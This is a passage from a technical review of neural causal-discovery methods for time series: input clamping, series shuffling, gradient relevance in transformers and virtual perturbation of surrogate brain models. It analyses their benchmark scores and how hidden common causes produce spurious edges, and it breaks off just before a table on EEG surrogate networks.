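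For the CausalFormer network, clamping mainly improved the delays, measured as the share of correctly found arrows that also have the right delay. Over the 50 datasets with known delays, the median improvement over CausalFormer's own method was 0.30 (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁶). The median F1 gain was 0.014 and not statistically significant (p = 0.124). However, CausalFormer's own method was a weak baseline for delays. On Lorenz-96, it got 40% of them right and clamping got 99%, but cMLP, an older neural method, got all of them right.

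### What a trivial graph would score

These F1 scores are hard to judge without a trivial graph's score for comparison. Self-loops, the arrows from a series to itself, appear to count, since Redden and colleagues credit a good result on one brain network partly to the self-loops in their graph. If every series in a fork depends on its own past, the true graph has three self-loops and two other arrows, so a graph with only the self-loops would score 0.75. Such a graph would also score 0.75 on a v-structure, and 0.67 on a diamond. The CNN clearly beat these scores on forks and diamonds, but not on v-structures.

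The simulated brain networks have about as many connections as regions. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Effective Connectivity Network Structure from fMRI Data*, count 5 connections among 5 regions and 61 among 50. Self-loops therefore make up about half of the true arrows, and a graph containing only self-loops would score roughly 0.65 on average over the 28 sets. The best result, 0.67, is barely higher, and the other three predictors score lower than self-loops alone would. CausalFormer's clamped graph contains 63% of the true arrows, so it must include some that are not self-loops, but 23% of its arrows are false.

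On Lorenz-96, a graph with every self-loop and one randomly directed arrow between each pair of variables would score about 0.53. The MLP, CNN and LSTM all score close to that, and only CausalFormer is clearly better.

As a control, Redden and colleagues randomly shuffled the table of responses, so that the scores no longer matched their arrows, and then chose a graph with Qbic as before. On Lorenz-96 the graphs were still reasonable, probably because so many of the possible arrows are true. On the larger brain networks they were much worse, which shows that the responses carry information there.

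### Four predictors, four sets of scores

On the fMRI data, F1 ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 depending on the predictor. The recordings, the true networks, the clamp and the rule for choosing arrows were the same each time, so the difference must come from the predictors. This is what one would expect if each graph describes the predictor that produced it. No architecture was best on every dataset. The CNN scored highest on three of the four small structures but lowest on the fMRI data.

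Some of the gap may come from training. Redden and colleagues kept the settings fixed for each type of network and did not tune them for accuracy, so a weaker network may have fitted the data less well. If all four networks had reached the best possible forecast, and the inputs varied independently, their graphs should largely have agreed.

A researcher who doesn't know the true graph could still use such disagreements by training several architectures and distrusting arrows that appear in only one. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because any good predictor of the second river relies on the first, so all four architectures would probably report the same spurious arrow.

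### How the method decides on a direction

Time order usually helps settle the direction of an arrow, because causes come before their effects. Causal-INSIGHT loses some of this help because it lets forecasts use the present values of other series. Suppose A acts on B within a single time step, so that B(t) = A(t) + noise, where A has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, and neither series depends on past values. The best forecast of B uses A, and the best forecast of A uses B. Once both series are on the same scale, the two weights are equal, at 0.89. The method keeps only the stronger direction, so which arrow it keeps depends on chance, including where each series happened to start.

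This matters most for the brain data. Most of the simulated scanners take a reading every 3 seconds, which is 60 times the neural delay of 50 milliseconds, so almost all of the influence happens between readings. FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, the web page for the simulations, reports that methods based on time lags perform very poorly on them, and that the direction of a connection is harder to recover than its existence. Allowing present values is a sensible response to such slow sampling, but the direction must then be inferred from the strengths of the responses.

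Keeping one direction per pair also removes true arrows on Lorenz-96, where each variable and its next neighbour drive each other. There are ten such pairs, so the rule drops 10 of the 40 true arrows. A graph with no other mistakes would score only 0.86.

The same equation contains a product of the kind that single clamps can miss. The influence of xᵢ₊₁ on xᵢ is proportional to xᵢ₋₁, so if xᵢ₋₁ is close to zero when xᵢ₊₁ is clamped, an accurate predictor's output for xᵢ will hardly change. Clamping a second variable along with xᵢ₊₁ would help only if that variable was xᵢ₋₁. Redden and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows quickly.

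### Benchmarks with a hidden common cause

The four small structures and Lorenz-96 include every variable that matters. Even the common cause in the fork is one of the predictor's inputs. Deleting that series would turn the fork into the two-river problem and would be an easy way to test what happens when causal sufficiency fails.

Three of the 28 fMRI sets contain something like a hidden common cause. Ji and colleagues list two with "shared inputs" and one with a "global mean confound". *A Multiscale Spatiotemporal Causal Mapping Algorithm for Revealing Neural Network Mechanisms* describes a shared input as an outside source that drives several regions at once, such as a sensory signal that the model leaves out. The global confound adds the same signal to every region, as scanner drift might. Redden and colleagues average these three sets with the other 25, so their overall scores do not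 show how much a hidden common cause worsened the results.

Ji and colleagues report results for each set separately, though for other methods. They ran ten existing algorithms, most of them not neural, on networks of five regions with and without shared inputs. Such a network has ten pairs of regions, five of them truly connected, so the ten algorithms together could report at most 50 false connections. Adding up their counts gives:

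| Recording per subject | False connections without shared inputs | False connections with shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 15 |
| 250 minutes | 8 | 24 |

Longer recordings made the results worse, as the river example would suggest. LiNGAM, one of the ten algorithms, reported no false connections in either set with shared inputs, and neither did Ji and colleagues' own algorithm. With the global confound, the ten algorithms reported one false connection in total, the same as without it. These results come from single networks, and the authors adjusted some algorithms' settings from set to set, so the exact counts matter less than the large increase.

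Causal sufficiency is one of Redden and colleagues' stated assumptions, and their benchmark scores are mostly evidence about cases in which it holds.

### Shuffling a whole series

UnCLe's network splits each series into several channels. Within each channel, a matrix predicts every series' next value from the current values of all the series, and a decoder combines the channels into an ordinary forecast. Unlike Causal-INSIGHT's predictors, this network uses only the past, so every arrow between two series runs forward in time.

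After training, Bi and colleagues put the values of one series, j, in random order and run the network again. For each other series i and time t, they compute how much the squared error has risen:

gain(j → i, t) = max(0, [x̂′ᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)]² − [x̂ᵢ(t) − xᵢ(t)]²)

Here xᵢ(t) is the recorded value, x̂ᵢ(t) is the normal forecast, and x̂′ᵢ(t) is the forecast with series j shuffled. The gains at each time form a graph, and averaging them over time gives one graph for the whole recording.

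Unlike a clamping score, the formula includes the recorded outcome, xᵢ(t). For a linear predictor with one input, the average gain before clipping at zero is twice the weight times the covariance between the input and the outcome. In the two-river example this is 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, which is the rise from 0.45 to 2.05 that shuffling produced. A hidden common cause affects both the weight and the covariance, so shuffling produces the spurious edge just as clamping does.

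Including the outcome lets a frozen network follow a changing system. Bi and colleagues simulated two series that drive each other, with X(t) = a Y(t−1) + noise and Y(t) = b X(t−1) + noise. The coefficients (a, b) start at (0.8, 0.1) and alternate with (0.2, 0.7) every 400 steps. UnCLe's stronger arrow correctly changed direction shortly after each switch.

Even a very simple predictor could do this. Suppose it settled on fixed compromise weights of 0.5 for Y → X and 0.4 for X → Y, and both series had variance 1. The average gains before clipping would be:

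| Period | Gain for Y → X | Gain for X → Y |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, b = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Clamping would give responses of 0.5 and 0.4 per unit in both periods, because the predictor never changes. A shuffling score therefore depends on both how much the predictor relies on an input and how closely that input was related to the outcome at the time. This is an advantage when studying a system that changes, but clamping is better for finding out only what the predictor does.

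### The effect of clipping at zero

At some time steps, shuffling an input improves the forecast by chance, so the change in error is negative. UnCLe sets these negative values to zero before averaging, so the average no longer measures the net change in error.

Suppose a series Y is pure noise with variance 0.25, an unrelated series X has variance 1.25, and training has accidentally given X a weight of 0.1 in the forecast of Y. Shuffling X doesn't change the average error, because X doesn't help predict Y. At individual time steps, though, the error rises about half the time and falls the other half. Clipping sets the falls to zero, so the average increase in error becomes about 0.05.

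So any input the predictor uses gets a positive score, whether or not it improves the forecasts. That suits a model graph, but Granger causality requires an improvement. The false score is small next to the 1.6 for the river arrow, and it does little harm if the analyst only ranks the arrows. It matters more in a large network, where many accidental weights can produce scores similar to those of weak true arrows. Averaging over time before clipping would avoid most of the problem, but the analyst would lose the separate graph for each moment.

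### UnCLe's results

Bi and colleagues mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC requires no cutoff, so UnCLe has no counterpart to Qbic in these tests. They also leave out self-loops because, they argue, these are nearly always true and the easiest to find. This makes their scores easier to interpret than F1 scores that include self-loops.

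On three versions of Lorenz-96, UnCLe scored 0.999, 0.940 and 0.922, the highest of all the methods tested. The best competitor scored 0.885 on the last version, which has 100 variables. UnCLe also came first on a simulated dataset with eight variables and long delays, and second on simulated financial data. On simulated fMRI data it scored 0.792, slightly below two older methods at 0.813 and 0.812. It may have done worse there because it uses only past values and the data are sampled slowly.

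These comparisons relied on choices that an analyst with real data could not make. The authors tuned every method, including their own, to maximise AUROC, which requires the true graph. Redden and colleagues likewise settled on extreme clamp values, and on zero for fMRI, after seeing which values gave the best results.

Even with the same data, how well a graph can be recovered depends on how the network is set up and trained. When Bi and colleagues had UnCLe's matrices cover four past steps instead of one, its AUROC on the first Lorenz-96 set fell from 0.999 to 0.877. When they trained the network only to reproduce its present inputs, not to forecast, they could not extract a useful graph, because each series could be reproduced from itself.

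They also compared shuffling with other disturbances on that Lorenz-96 set. Adding noise to a series gave 0.981 and replacing it with zeros gave 0.974, compared with 0.999 for shuffling. They argue that zeros take the network outside the range of its training data, while added noise leaves some of the original signal in place. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that shuffling is better. The argument about zeros may also apply to the masking step in Qbic.

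Shuffling can also produce unrealistic inputs, since it keeps a series' values but not their order or their relation to the other series. A shuffled temperature record can jump from a July noon reading to a January midnight reading within an hour, while the electricity demand series stays unchanged. A clamp changes only one value, so most of the input remains realistic, but the extreme value it sets may be just as implausible in context.

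For recordings of real systems, there was no true graph to compare with. Bi and colleagues applied UnCLe to the joint angles of a person jumping forward. Its graphs had many connections during the crouch, fewer in flight and more again on landing, which they consider biomechanically plausible. They also say that UnCLe preserved the connections between adjacent joints better than its competitors, but by their own figures it missed 62.0% of them, while the two other methods missed 62.2% and 60.0%. Adjacency is a doubtful standard anyway, because the nervous system sends coordinated commands to the arms and legs. The recording contains only the joint angles, so these commands are an obvious hidden common cause.

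### The claim about the generating mechanism

Bi and colleagues justify shuffling with a stronger claim than Redden and colleagues make, that the trained model "has learned an approximation of the data's causal generative mechanism". If so, shuffling a true cause would worsen the forecasts of its effects, and the rise in error would reveal a causal link in the world.

Accurate forecasts do not establish this. In the two-river example, the best predictor of the second river uses the first, even though the first plays no part in generating the second. The claim is more reasonable when the inputs include every common cause and vary independently, as in Lorenz-96, where UnCLe did best.

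The same paper is more cautious in its closing pages, where it describes the graphs as hypotheses that depend on assumptions such as the absence of hidden confounders. It does not prove that UnCLe recovers the true graph under any stated conditions, and it recommends checking the graphs with experts and, where possible, with controlled experiments.

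## Transformer forecasters read by their gradients

Bi and colleagues assumed that an accurate forecaster has learned the mechanism behind its data. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) prove a version of this claim in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. Under four assumptions, the past values that affect the best possible forecast are exactly the direct causes of the next value, so the model graph and the world graph are the same. Wang and colleagues then train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated time series and draw graphs from the networks' gradients.

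### A gradient is a very small intervention

Clamping usually changes an input by a large amount, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. If an input x rises by h, the forecast changes by (f(x + h) − f(x))/h per unit, and the gradient is the value this ratio approaches as h shrinks to zero. In the electricity example, the gradient of the price forecast with respect to demand is 0.6, the same as the response to a change of one unit. For a curved predictor such as f(x) = x², the change per unit depends on how far the input moves. It is 7 when x rises from 3 to 4 and 6.01 when x rises from 3 to 3.01, while the gradient at 3 is 6.

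If the forecast is x², its gradient is 0 at x = 0, even though the forecast depends on x. Wang and colleagues therefore average the squared gradient over the whole recording. For x² with a standardised Gaussian input, this average is 4. Averaging the squared gradient also helps detect products of inputs, like those in Lorenz-96, which a single clamp can miss.

Gradients take little compute, since one backward pass through a network gives the gradient of a forecast with respect to every input, but they miss sudden jumps. Suppose a heater switches on whenever the temperature falls below 18 degrees. A predictor that has learned this rule forecasts constant power on each side of the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but clamping the temperature to 10 degrees would reveal the dependence. The theorem's smoothness condition rules out such jumps.

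### The theorem

Let p(Xᵢ,ₜ | past) be the probability distribution of the next value of series i, given the recent past of all the measured series. Wang and colleagues measure how sensitive this distribution is to the value of series j from ℓ steps earlier:

H = E[(∂ log p(Xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂Xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)²]

Their theorem is that series j acts directly on series i after ℓ steps if and only if H is greater than zero.

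The definition uses the whole distribution because a cause can change the spread of an outcome without changing its average. For example, if Y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance eˣ, the best forecast of Y is 0 for every X. The forecast's gradient with respect to X is therefore zero, but H is ½, so the theorem correctly gives an arrow from X to Y.

If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, H is the average squared gradient of the best forecast, divided by the noise variance. For the two rivers with unmeasured rain, H for the effect of the first river on the second is 0.8²/0.45, or about 1.42. The true graph has no arrow from the first river to the second, so that example must violate at least one of the assumptions.

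The proof must show that H is positive for every input that is a direct cause and zero for every other input.

The assumptions imply that the next value depends on the past only through its direct causes. When those are held fixed, changing any other past value does not change the distribution of the next value. The derivative with respect to that other value is therefore zero everywhere, and so is its H.

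Wang and colleagues show that every direct cause has a positive H by considering an input whose H is zero. The derivative is then zero almost everywhere, so the distribution does not depend on that input, and the next value is statistically independent of it given all the other inputs. The input therefore cannot be a direct cause, because the faithfulness assumption rules out a direct cause being independent of its effect by coincidence.

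A zero derivative implies no dependence only if the inputs can take any combination of values within their ranges. This condition formalizes independent variation, and it fails when two inputs always have equal values.

### Conditional exogeneity

The assumption about hidden causes, *conditional exogeneity*, is that any hidden influences on the next value are independent of all the other inputs, given that value's direct measured causes. White and Lu (2010) had already shown in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems* that a condition of this kind makes Granger causality equivalent to a structural notion of cause.

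Conditional exogeneity is weaker than causal sufficiency, because it allows some hidden common causes. Suppose that memoryless rain reached both rivers in the same hour:

- X(t) = Z(t) + e(t)
- Y(t) = Z(t) + u(t)

The rain is still an unmeasured common cause, so causal sufficiency fails. But no earlier reading contains information about this hour's rain, so the past of one river doesn't help predict the other, and the model graph correctly has no arrows. In the original example, the rain reached the first river an hour before the second, so the first gauge's readings contained information about rain that had not yet reached the second river. This violates conditional exogeneity. The first gauge's reading then has a positive H even though it is not a cause of the second river's level, and the graph gains a spurious edge.

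The extra generality is limited, because many hidden causes persist. If the rain reaches both rivers in the same hour but has a correlation of 0.8 from one hour to the next, the best forecast of either river from the latest reading of each gives both readings a weight of 0.36, so the graph has spurious edges in both directions. Conditional exogeneity is most useful for brief shocks that hit all the series at once, and much less useful for weather, hormones or economic conditions.

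Granger causality has the same limitation, for which Löwe and colleagues cite the textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), *Elements of Causal Inference*.

### The other three assumptions

The theorem also assumes that no variable affects another within a single time step. Suppose that temperature raises electricity demand an hour later, and that demand raises the price within the same hour. A forecaster given only past readings has no value for current demand, so it predicts the price partly from the previous hour's temperature. With the coefficients of the earlier example, the weight on temperature would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. As with a hidden cause, H would be positive and the graph would show a direct arrow from temperature to price, although temperature affects price only through demand.

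The input window must also be long enough to include every direct cause. A cause further back is effectively hidden, even if the data set contains it. This is why the first river kept its spurious weight when the forecaster had an exact rainfall record but its input window covered only the latest hour.

Without *faithfulness*, a direct cause can have an H of zero, so that its arrow is missed, as when the diverted water exactly cancelled the effect of the rain. That example satisfies conditional exogeneity, because the only input related to the hidden rain is X(t−1), which is a true cause of Y(t). Wang and colleagues give the usual defence, that exact cancellation has probability zero, and add that any small change to the system removes it.

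If all common causes are measured, paths cannot cancel each other here, because holding every other input fixed blocks every path except the direct arrow. The exceptions are unusual cases, such as an input that only flips the sign of a symmetric noise term.

The theorem also guarantees only that an arrow exists. The sign of the predictor's response can still be wrong, as it was for weaker versions of the diversion.

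### From a trained transformer to a graph

The proof applies to any model that fits the conditional distribution well enough, and Wang and colleagues found that a simple convolutional network performed about as well as a transformer in many of their tests. They prefer transformers because they expect them to scale better to large and varied data.

The network has four layers and receives one token (a unit of input) for each series at each past time step. It learns to predict the next value of every series by minimising squared error. A forecaster trained this way estimates only the average of the next value, so in practice the method would miss the arrow from X to Y in the example where X affects only the variance of Y.

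They replace the plain gradient with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards from a forecast through the layers, dividing the forecast among the inputs. In their implementation, the relevance of an input is its value multiplied by a gradient, with adjustments at the attention and normalisation layers that make the result more stable. For the two-river predictor, the relevance of X(t−1) would be 0.8 times its value. They average the absolute relevance over the recording to get one score for each arrow.

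As a check, they raised each input by one standard deviation and recorded the average effect on the forecasts. These effects correlated strongly with the relevance scores, especially on linear data, where the network had learned the graph more accurately. The scores therefore measure much the same thing as an ordinary input intervention.

To draw a graph, the method keeps the k highest-scoring inputs for each series, usually with k = 3. The simulated series have three direct causes each on average, so this choice sets roughly the right number of arrows in advance. When the network had learned the structure well, a k far from 3 made the results noticeably worse.

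### Why attention weights are a poor guide

Each layer of a transformer updates its tokens by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights set the proportions. Reading a large weight as an arrow in a causal graph works fairly well with a single layer. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that a simplified two-layer transformer, trained on sequences generated from a tree-shaped causal graph, stores that graph in its first attention layer.

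In deeper networks, a token soon carries information from other inputs as well as its own. Suppose the first layer copies information about temperature into the demand token, and the second layer forecasts the price from the demand token alone. The second layer's attention weights would point to demand, even if the forecast depended entirely on temperature. Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025) describe the same problem in *Transforming Causality*, in a network where a user has forbidden one variable to influence another. After two layers, the influence can still arrive through a third variable. A gradient follows the information through every layer. In Wang and colleagues' tests of deep transformers, attention scores revealed little about the graph.

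### Simulations with every cause measured

Wang and colleagues generated their data with the simulator from *Data Generating Process to Evaluate Causal Discovery Techniques for Time Series Data* (2021), which produces series from a known graph. The basic version has 10 series, linear effects and delays of up to 5 steps. This gives 500 possible arrows, of which about 27 are true. They varied one property at a time and used between 50,000 and a million time steps.

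Four of the competing methods matter most here. VAR-LiNGAM and DYNOTEARS fit linear models, and DYNOTEARS adds a penalty that favours sparse graphs. PCMCI tests whether two variables remain related after accounting for others. TCDF uses a convolutional network. These are the F1 scores, with an arrow counting as correct only if its delay is also correct:

| Simulated data | Transformer | Best competing method |
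|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 series | 0.95 | 0.98 (VAR-LiNGAM) |
| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.97 (VAR-LiNGAM) |
| Linear, delays up to 50 steps | 0.98 | 0.89 (DYNOTEARS) |
| Nonlinear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.18 (TCDF) |
| Monotonic effects | 0.40 | 0.36 (PCMCI) |
| Monotonic and piecewise linear effects | 0.73 | 0.40 (PCMCI) |
| Effects from small neural networks, noise added afterwards | 0.64 | 0.59 (PCMCI) |
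| Effects from small neural networks, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 (PCMCI) |
| Two linear regimes, a million steps | 0.79 | 0.56 (VAR-LiNGAM) |
| Ten linear regimes, a million steps | 0.25 | 0.19 (VAR-LiNGAM) |

In the basic linear test, the transformer scored as high as the selection rule allows. The rule picks three arrows for each of 10 series, or 30 in total, but only about 27 arrows are true, so the F1 score cannot exceed 0.95. On nonlinear data the transformer still usually beat the alternatives, but it often missed a third or more of the true arrows. The theorem is about a perfect forecaster, and these networks were still imperfect.

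In the tests with several regimes, each part of the recording has its own randomly drawn graph. With two regimes, the transformer's score rose from 0.62 with 50,000 steps of data to 0.79 with a million. The older methods fit a single graph to the whole recording, which puts them at a disadvantage when the graph changes. With ten regimes, even the transformer found only about a quarter of the true arrows. It needed much less data when each regime differed only slightly from the one before.

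Averaged over the experiments, the transformer's F1 score was 0.62, against 0.37 for the best competitor. That gap overstates its advantage, partly because Wang and colleagues mostly ran the competitors with default settings. With 100 linear series, PCMCI found every true arrow but also reported about 2,500 false ones out of 50,000 possible arrows, for an F1 of 0.18. That 5% false-positive rate is what a 5% significance threshold would produce by chance. A stricter threshold would have removed most of the false arrows, while the transformer's quota of three arrows per series already limited its own.

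The ordinary multivariate Granger test also did better than its scores suggest. Its precision, the share of reported arrows that are true, was 0.20 with delays of up to 5 steps, 0.10 with 10, 0.04 with 25 and 0.02 with 50, which is one divided by the maximum delay in each case. Most likely, the test picked mostly correct pairs of series and the scoring then counted an arrow at every possible delay. If so, a classical test found most of the right pairs on these linear data.

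### Simulations with hidden variables

Wang and colleagues then hid 3, 5 or 10 of the variables that drive the measured series. The counts below follow from their precision and recall figures, averaged over several simulations:

| Hidden variables | True arrows | False arrows, transformer | F1, transformer | False arrows, PCMCI | F1, DYNOTEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3 | 2.7 | 0.95 | 25.1 | 0.95 |
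| 3 | 22.7 | 7.3 | 0.86 | 31.0 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.80 | 35.0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 0.60 | 52.7 | 0.93 |

They conclude that transformers tend to learn spurious links and get worse as the number of hidden variables grows. The conclusion is plausible, but these scores are weak evidence for it. In every row, the transformer's true and false arrows add up to 30, the quota of three for each of 10 series. The number of true arrows between measured series falls by half, probably because some of each series' three causes are now hidden. The transformer found all the remaining true arrows every time, so false ones had to fill the rest of the quota. A perfect ranking of the arrows would have produced nearly the same fall in F1. A measure without a cutoff, such as AUROC, would have shown whether the network ranked spurious arrows above true ones.

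PCMCI has no quota, so its results are more informative. It reported 25 false arrows with no hidden variables, about what chance would produce at a 5% threshold, and 53 with ten hidden variables. Roughly half of those 53 are therefore probably due to the hidden variables.

DYNOTEARS, by contrast, produced no false arrows in any of these tests. Wang and colleagues attribute the better results of such methods to their preference for sparse graphs. A sparsity penalty would help if the hidden variables created many weak dependencies, because it would remove them even when a large sample made them detectable, but it would not help with the two rivers, where the spurious weight is 0.8.

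By default, the simulation's hidden variables do not depend on their own past values. A hidden variable therefore creates a spurious edge between two series only if it reaches them after different delays, as in the original river example. Real hidden variables often persist, and simulating persistent ones would probably have produced more and stronger spurious edges.

Wang and colleagues suggest judging arrows partly by their consistency, since true arrows tended to rank high in most individual forecasts. This may remove accidental arrows, but the spurious arrow from the first river to the second would still look very consistent, because the first river is the only useful input for forecasting the second in every hour of the recording.

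### Repairing the graph afterwards

To deal with hidden variables, Wang and colleagues pass the transformer's graph to LPCMCI, a search method that can attribute a link between two series to a hidden common cause. Limiting the search to the arrows in that graph makes it much faster. They report substantially higher accuracy than with the transformer alone for 3, 5 and 10 hidden variables, but show the results only as a curve and don't give numerical F1 scores.

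Some improvement in the F1 score was almost guaranteed. With ten hidden variables, the quota alone made more than half of the 30 arrows false, so any reasonable test that removed arrows would have raised the score. The published comparison also doesn't show how well LPCMCI would have done without the transformer's graph as a starting point.

The repair depends on the transformer finding every true arrow, because the later search cannot add one that is missing from its starting list. The transformer found them all in the hidden-variable tests, where recall was 1.00. On the nonlinear data without hidden variables, recall ranged from 0.42 to 0.77, so a test combining nonlinear effects with hidden variables would be much harder.

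Huang and colleagues offer a manual alternative for their own transformer. A user who recognises a false arrow, such as one from ice cream sales to drownings, can delete it and retrain the network with that connection blocked. This uses knowledge that isn't in the data, but it removes only the false arrows that someone already suspects.

### Whether a transformer is "inherently" a causal learner

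The theorem gives good reason to trust a forecaster's graph in a fully measured system with delayed effects, varied inputs and plenty of data. The linear simulations agree with it. The word "inherently" in the title suggests a broader claim, that learning to forecast is enough for a transformer to learn causes.

Training sometimes favours causes over other useful inputs. Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, analyse a simplified transformer and find that when the causes are strongly correlated, gradient descent filters out spurious cues and the model relies almost entirely on the causes. But this requires the causes to be among the inputs, so a network with no rainfall record cannot switch from using the first river to using the rain.

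In Wang and colleagues' other experiments, too, the accuracy of the graphs seemed to depend more on the data and the quality of the fit than on the transformer itself. They tested a one-layer transformer with an added sparsity constraint on three benchmarks modelled on real air-quality, traffic and medical data. Its AUROC scores were 0.87 for air quality, 0.70 for traffic and 0.72 for the medical data. A plain two-layer network scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87, and its medical score was the best of any method. They also tested Chronos-2, a large forecasting model pretrained on many time series, without training it further. It forecast well but produced poor graphs, and they describe such models as noisy discoverers that may not yet be practical for real applications.

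Wang and colleagues assume causal sufficiency in most of their experiments. They call the current architecture's lack of a mechanism for hidden variables a limitation and leave it to future work. A better architecture could help where the data contain some trace of the hidden cause, but they may contain none, as in the example of the two rivers. If the first river fed the second, instead of rain feeding both, we could have Y(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + noise, with a noise variance of 0.45 and X as independent noise of variance 1.25. The two gauges would then produce records with exactly the same probability distribution as before, so no forecaster trained on those records alone, however large, could distinguish the two cases.

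## Virtual stimulation of a surrogate brain

A neuroscientist can test whether one brain region influences another by stimulating the first and recording from the second. *Effective connectivity* is this directed causal influence between regions. It differs from *structural connectivity*, the physical wiring, and from *functional connectivity*, the undirected correlation between two regions' signals. A correct map of effective connectivity would be a world graph of the brain.

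The most direct ways to stimulate a human brain need electrodes inside the skull, so researchers mostly use them in patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons, and only at the sites where the electrodes lie. *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Methods*, 2025) proposes stimulating a neural network instead. The researchers train the network to predict a person's brain scans, then change one region's input at a time and read the responses in all the others. They call the network a surrogate brain and the method Neural Perturbational Inference (NPI). Their atlas divides the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into 360 regions, and a computer can test all 129,240 directed pairs, which no surgical study could do in one person.

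According to *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain*, a review of these models, surrogates may help doctors choose where to stimulate patients with Parkinson's disease or depression. If doctors relied on a map drawn from a surrogate, a spurious edge could do harm, because stimulating the region where the edge starts would produce no response in the region where it ends.

### Nudging one region

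Luo and colleagues used resting-state fMRI, in which people lie in the scanner without a task, from 800 healthy participants in the Human Connectome Project. The scans measure every brain region every 0.72 seconds. For each participant, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next reading in all regions from the last three. For N regions, this is an ordinary multilayer network with 3N inputs, hidden layers of 2N and 0.8N units, and N outputs. They used 379 regions, 360 in the cortex and 19 below it, so each network has about 1.2 million weights.

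They then froze the network and raised the latest reading of one region by Δ, which is half the standard deviation of the signals. The effective connectivity (EC) from region i to region j is the average change in the forecast for j:

EC(i → j) = average over t of [fⱼ(xₜ + Δeᵢ, xₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₂) − fⱼ(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₂)]

Here xₜ lists every region's reading at time t, fⱼ is the network's forecast for region j, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 for region i and zeros elsewhere. A positive result counts as an excitatory connection and a negative one as inhibitory. Since a response can depend on activity in the rest of the brain, they repeated the nudge at every time point in the scan and averaged the results, first within each participant and then across all 800.

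This is an input intervention followed by a one-step response. If the forecast for one region contained 0.2 times the latest reading of another, and the signals had a standard deviation of 1, making Δ 0.5, the EC would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. For any linear predictor, the EC is Δ times the weight on the latest reading. Linear Granger analysis relies on the same kind of weight, so NPI needs causal sufficiency just as much. Luo and colleagues justify their causal reading on the principle that if changing one variable substantially alters another, the first causes the second. But they make the change in the surrogate, so the principle only establishes what causes the surrogate's output.

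The formula also leaves some influences out. The average keeps the sign of each response, so an influence that is positive in half of all brain states and equally negative in the rest would come out as zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this by squaring their gradients. NPI also changes only the latest of the three readings. Suppose the forecast for region B contains 0.5 times A's latest reading minus 0.5 times the one before. The surrogate then responds to changes in A, so a lasting rise in A would have no lasting effect on B, but the connection would still come out as excitatory in NPI.

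The three readings are so similar that the way the network divides its weight among them is partly arbitrary. Luo and colleagues kept only fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz, which take 10 to 100 seconds per cycle. If the signal had equal power across that band, successive readings would correlate at about 0.96, and the typical change from one to the next would be about 0.27 standard deviations. A nudge of half a standard deviation is nearly twice that, and it lacks the gradual rise that comes before any real change of this size. Luo and colleagues found that the size of the nudge made little difference to the map's accuracy, but they tested this on a simulated network whose signals had no such filter.

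Before using a surrogate, they checked that it behaved like a brain. They fed its predictions back in as inputs to generate artificial scans, then computed the correlations between regions. Averaged over the 800 participants, these matched the real functional connectivity with a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the network fits the data, but it doesn't show that the network's arrows are right. With suitable noise added, the two-river predictor would reproduce every correlation between the gauges exactly, even though its only arrow is spurious.

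### Tests on simulated brains

Luo and colleagues also tested NPI on three kinds of simulated data with known connections. The simplest came from a random network in which each unit's activity decays towards zero while the other units push it up or down, with independent noise in each unit. To measure the true effects, they raised one unit's activity in the simulator and recorded the change one reading later. The effects that NPI found in the surrogate correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, a clearly better match than a Granger analysis gave. Accuracy fell slightly with more noise, and larger networks needed longer recordings.

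On simulated fMRI networks of 5 to 10 regions, NPI distinguished connected from unconnected pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC near 1. It beat both Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling, which fits an explicit model of neural activity chosen in advance.

The last and most realistic simulation had 66 regions, wired according to diffusion imaging, which traces nerve fibres from the movement of water in the brain. To find the true effects, the researchers changed the electrical current entering a region and measured the simulated blood-oxygen signals four readings, or 2.9 seconds, later. NPI's results again agreed better than Granger's with both the true effects and the wiring.

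The 2.9-second wait points to a difficulty with fMRI, which measures blood oxygen, while regions influence one another through nerve signals. Raising a blood-oxygen reading in the surrogate therefore corresponds only loosely to stimulating neurons. If the blood vessels in one region respond faster than those in another, the first region can appear to become active earlier even when its neurons respond later. The 66-region simulation uses the same blood response everywhere, so it does not test the effect of such differences.

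In all three simulations, the surrogate received the signals of every simulated region. The good scores therefore show that NPI can recover connections, including nonlinear ones, when no region is missing, but they provide little evidence about how it performs when some regions are unmeasured.

### A better forecast with worse connections

An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Perturbing a Neural Network to Infer Effective Connectivity* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), found that the choice of surrogate matters a great deal. It used simulated electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity and takes readings much faster than fMRI. In the smaller simulation, the first of three regions drives the other two. The researchers trained five types of network, each in four sizes, to predict the next 24 readings from the previous 76, with readings 10 milliseconds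 apart. They then nudged a group of neurons in the simulator, recorded the true effects, and compared them with the changes in each network's forecasts.

An analyst with real EEG would not know the true effects, so they would probably choose the network with the lowest forecast error. This table shows the size of each network type that forecast best. The GRU, like the LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps.

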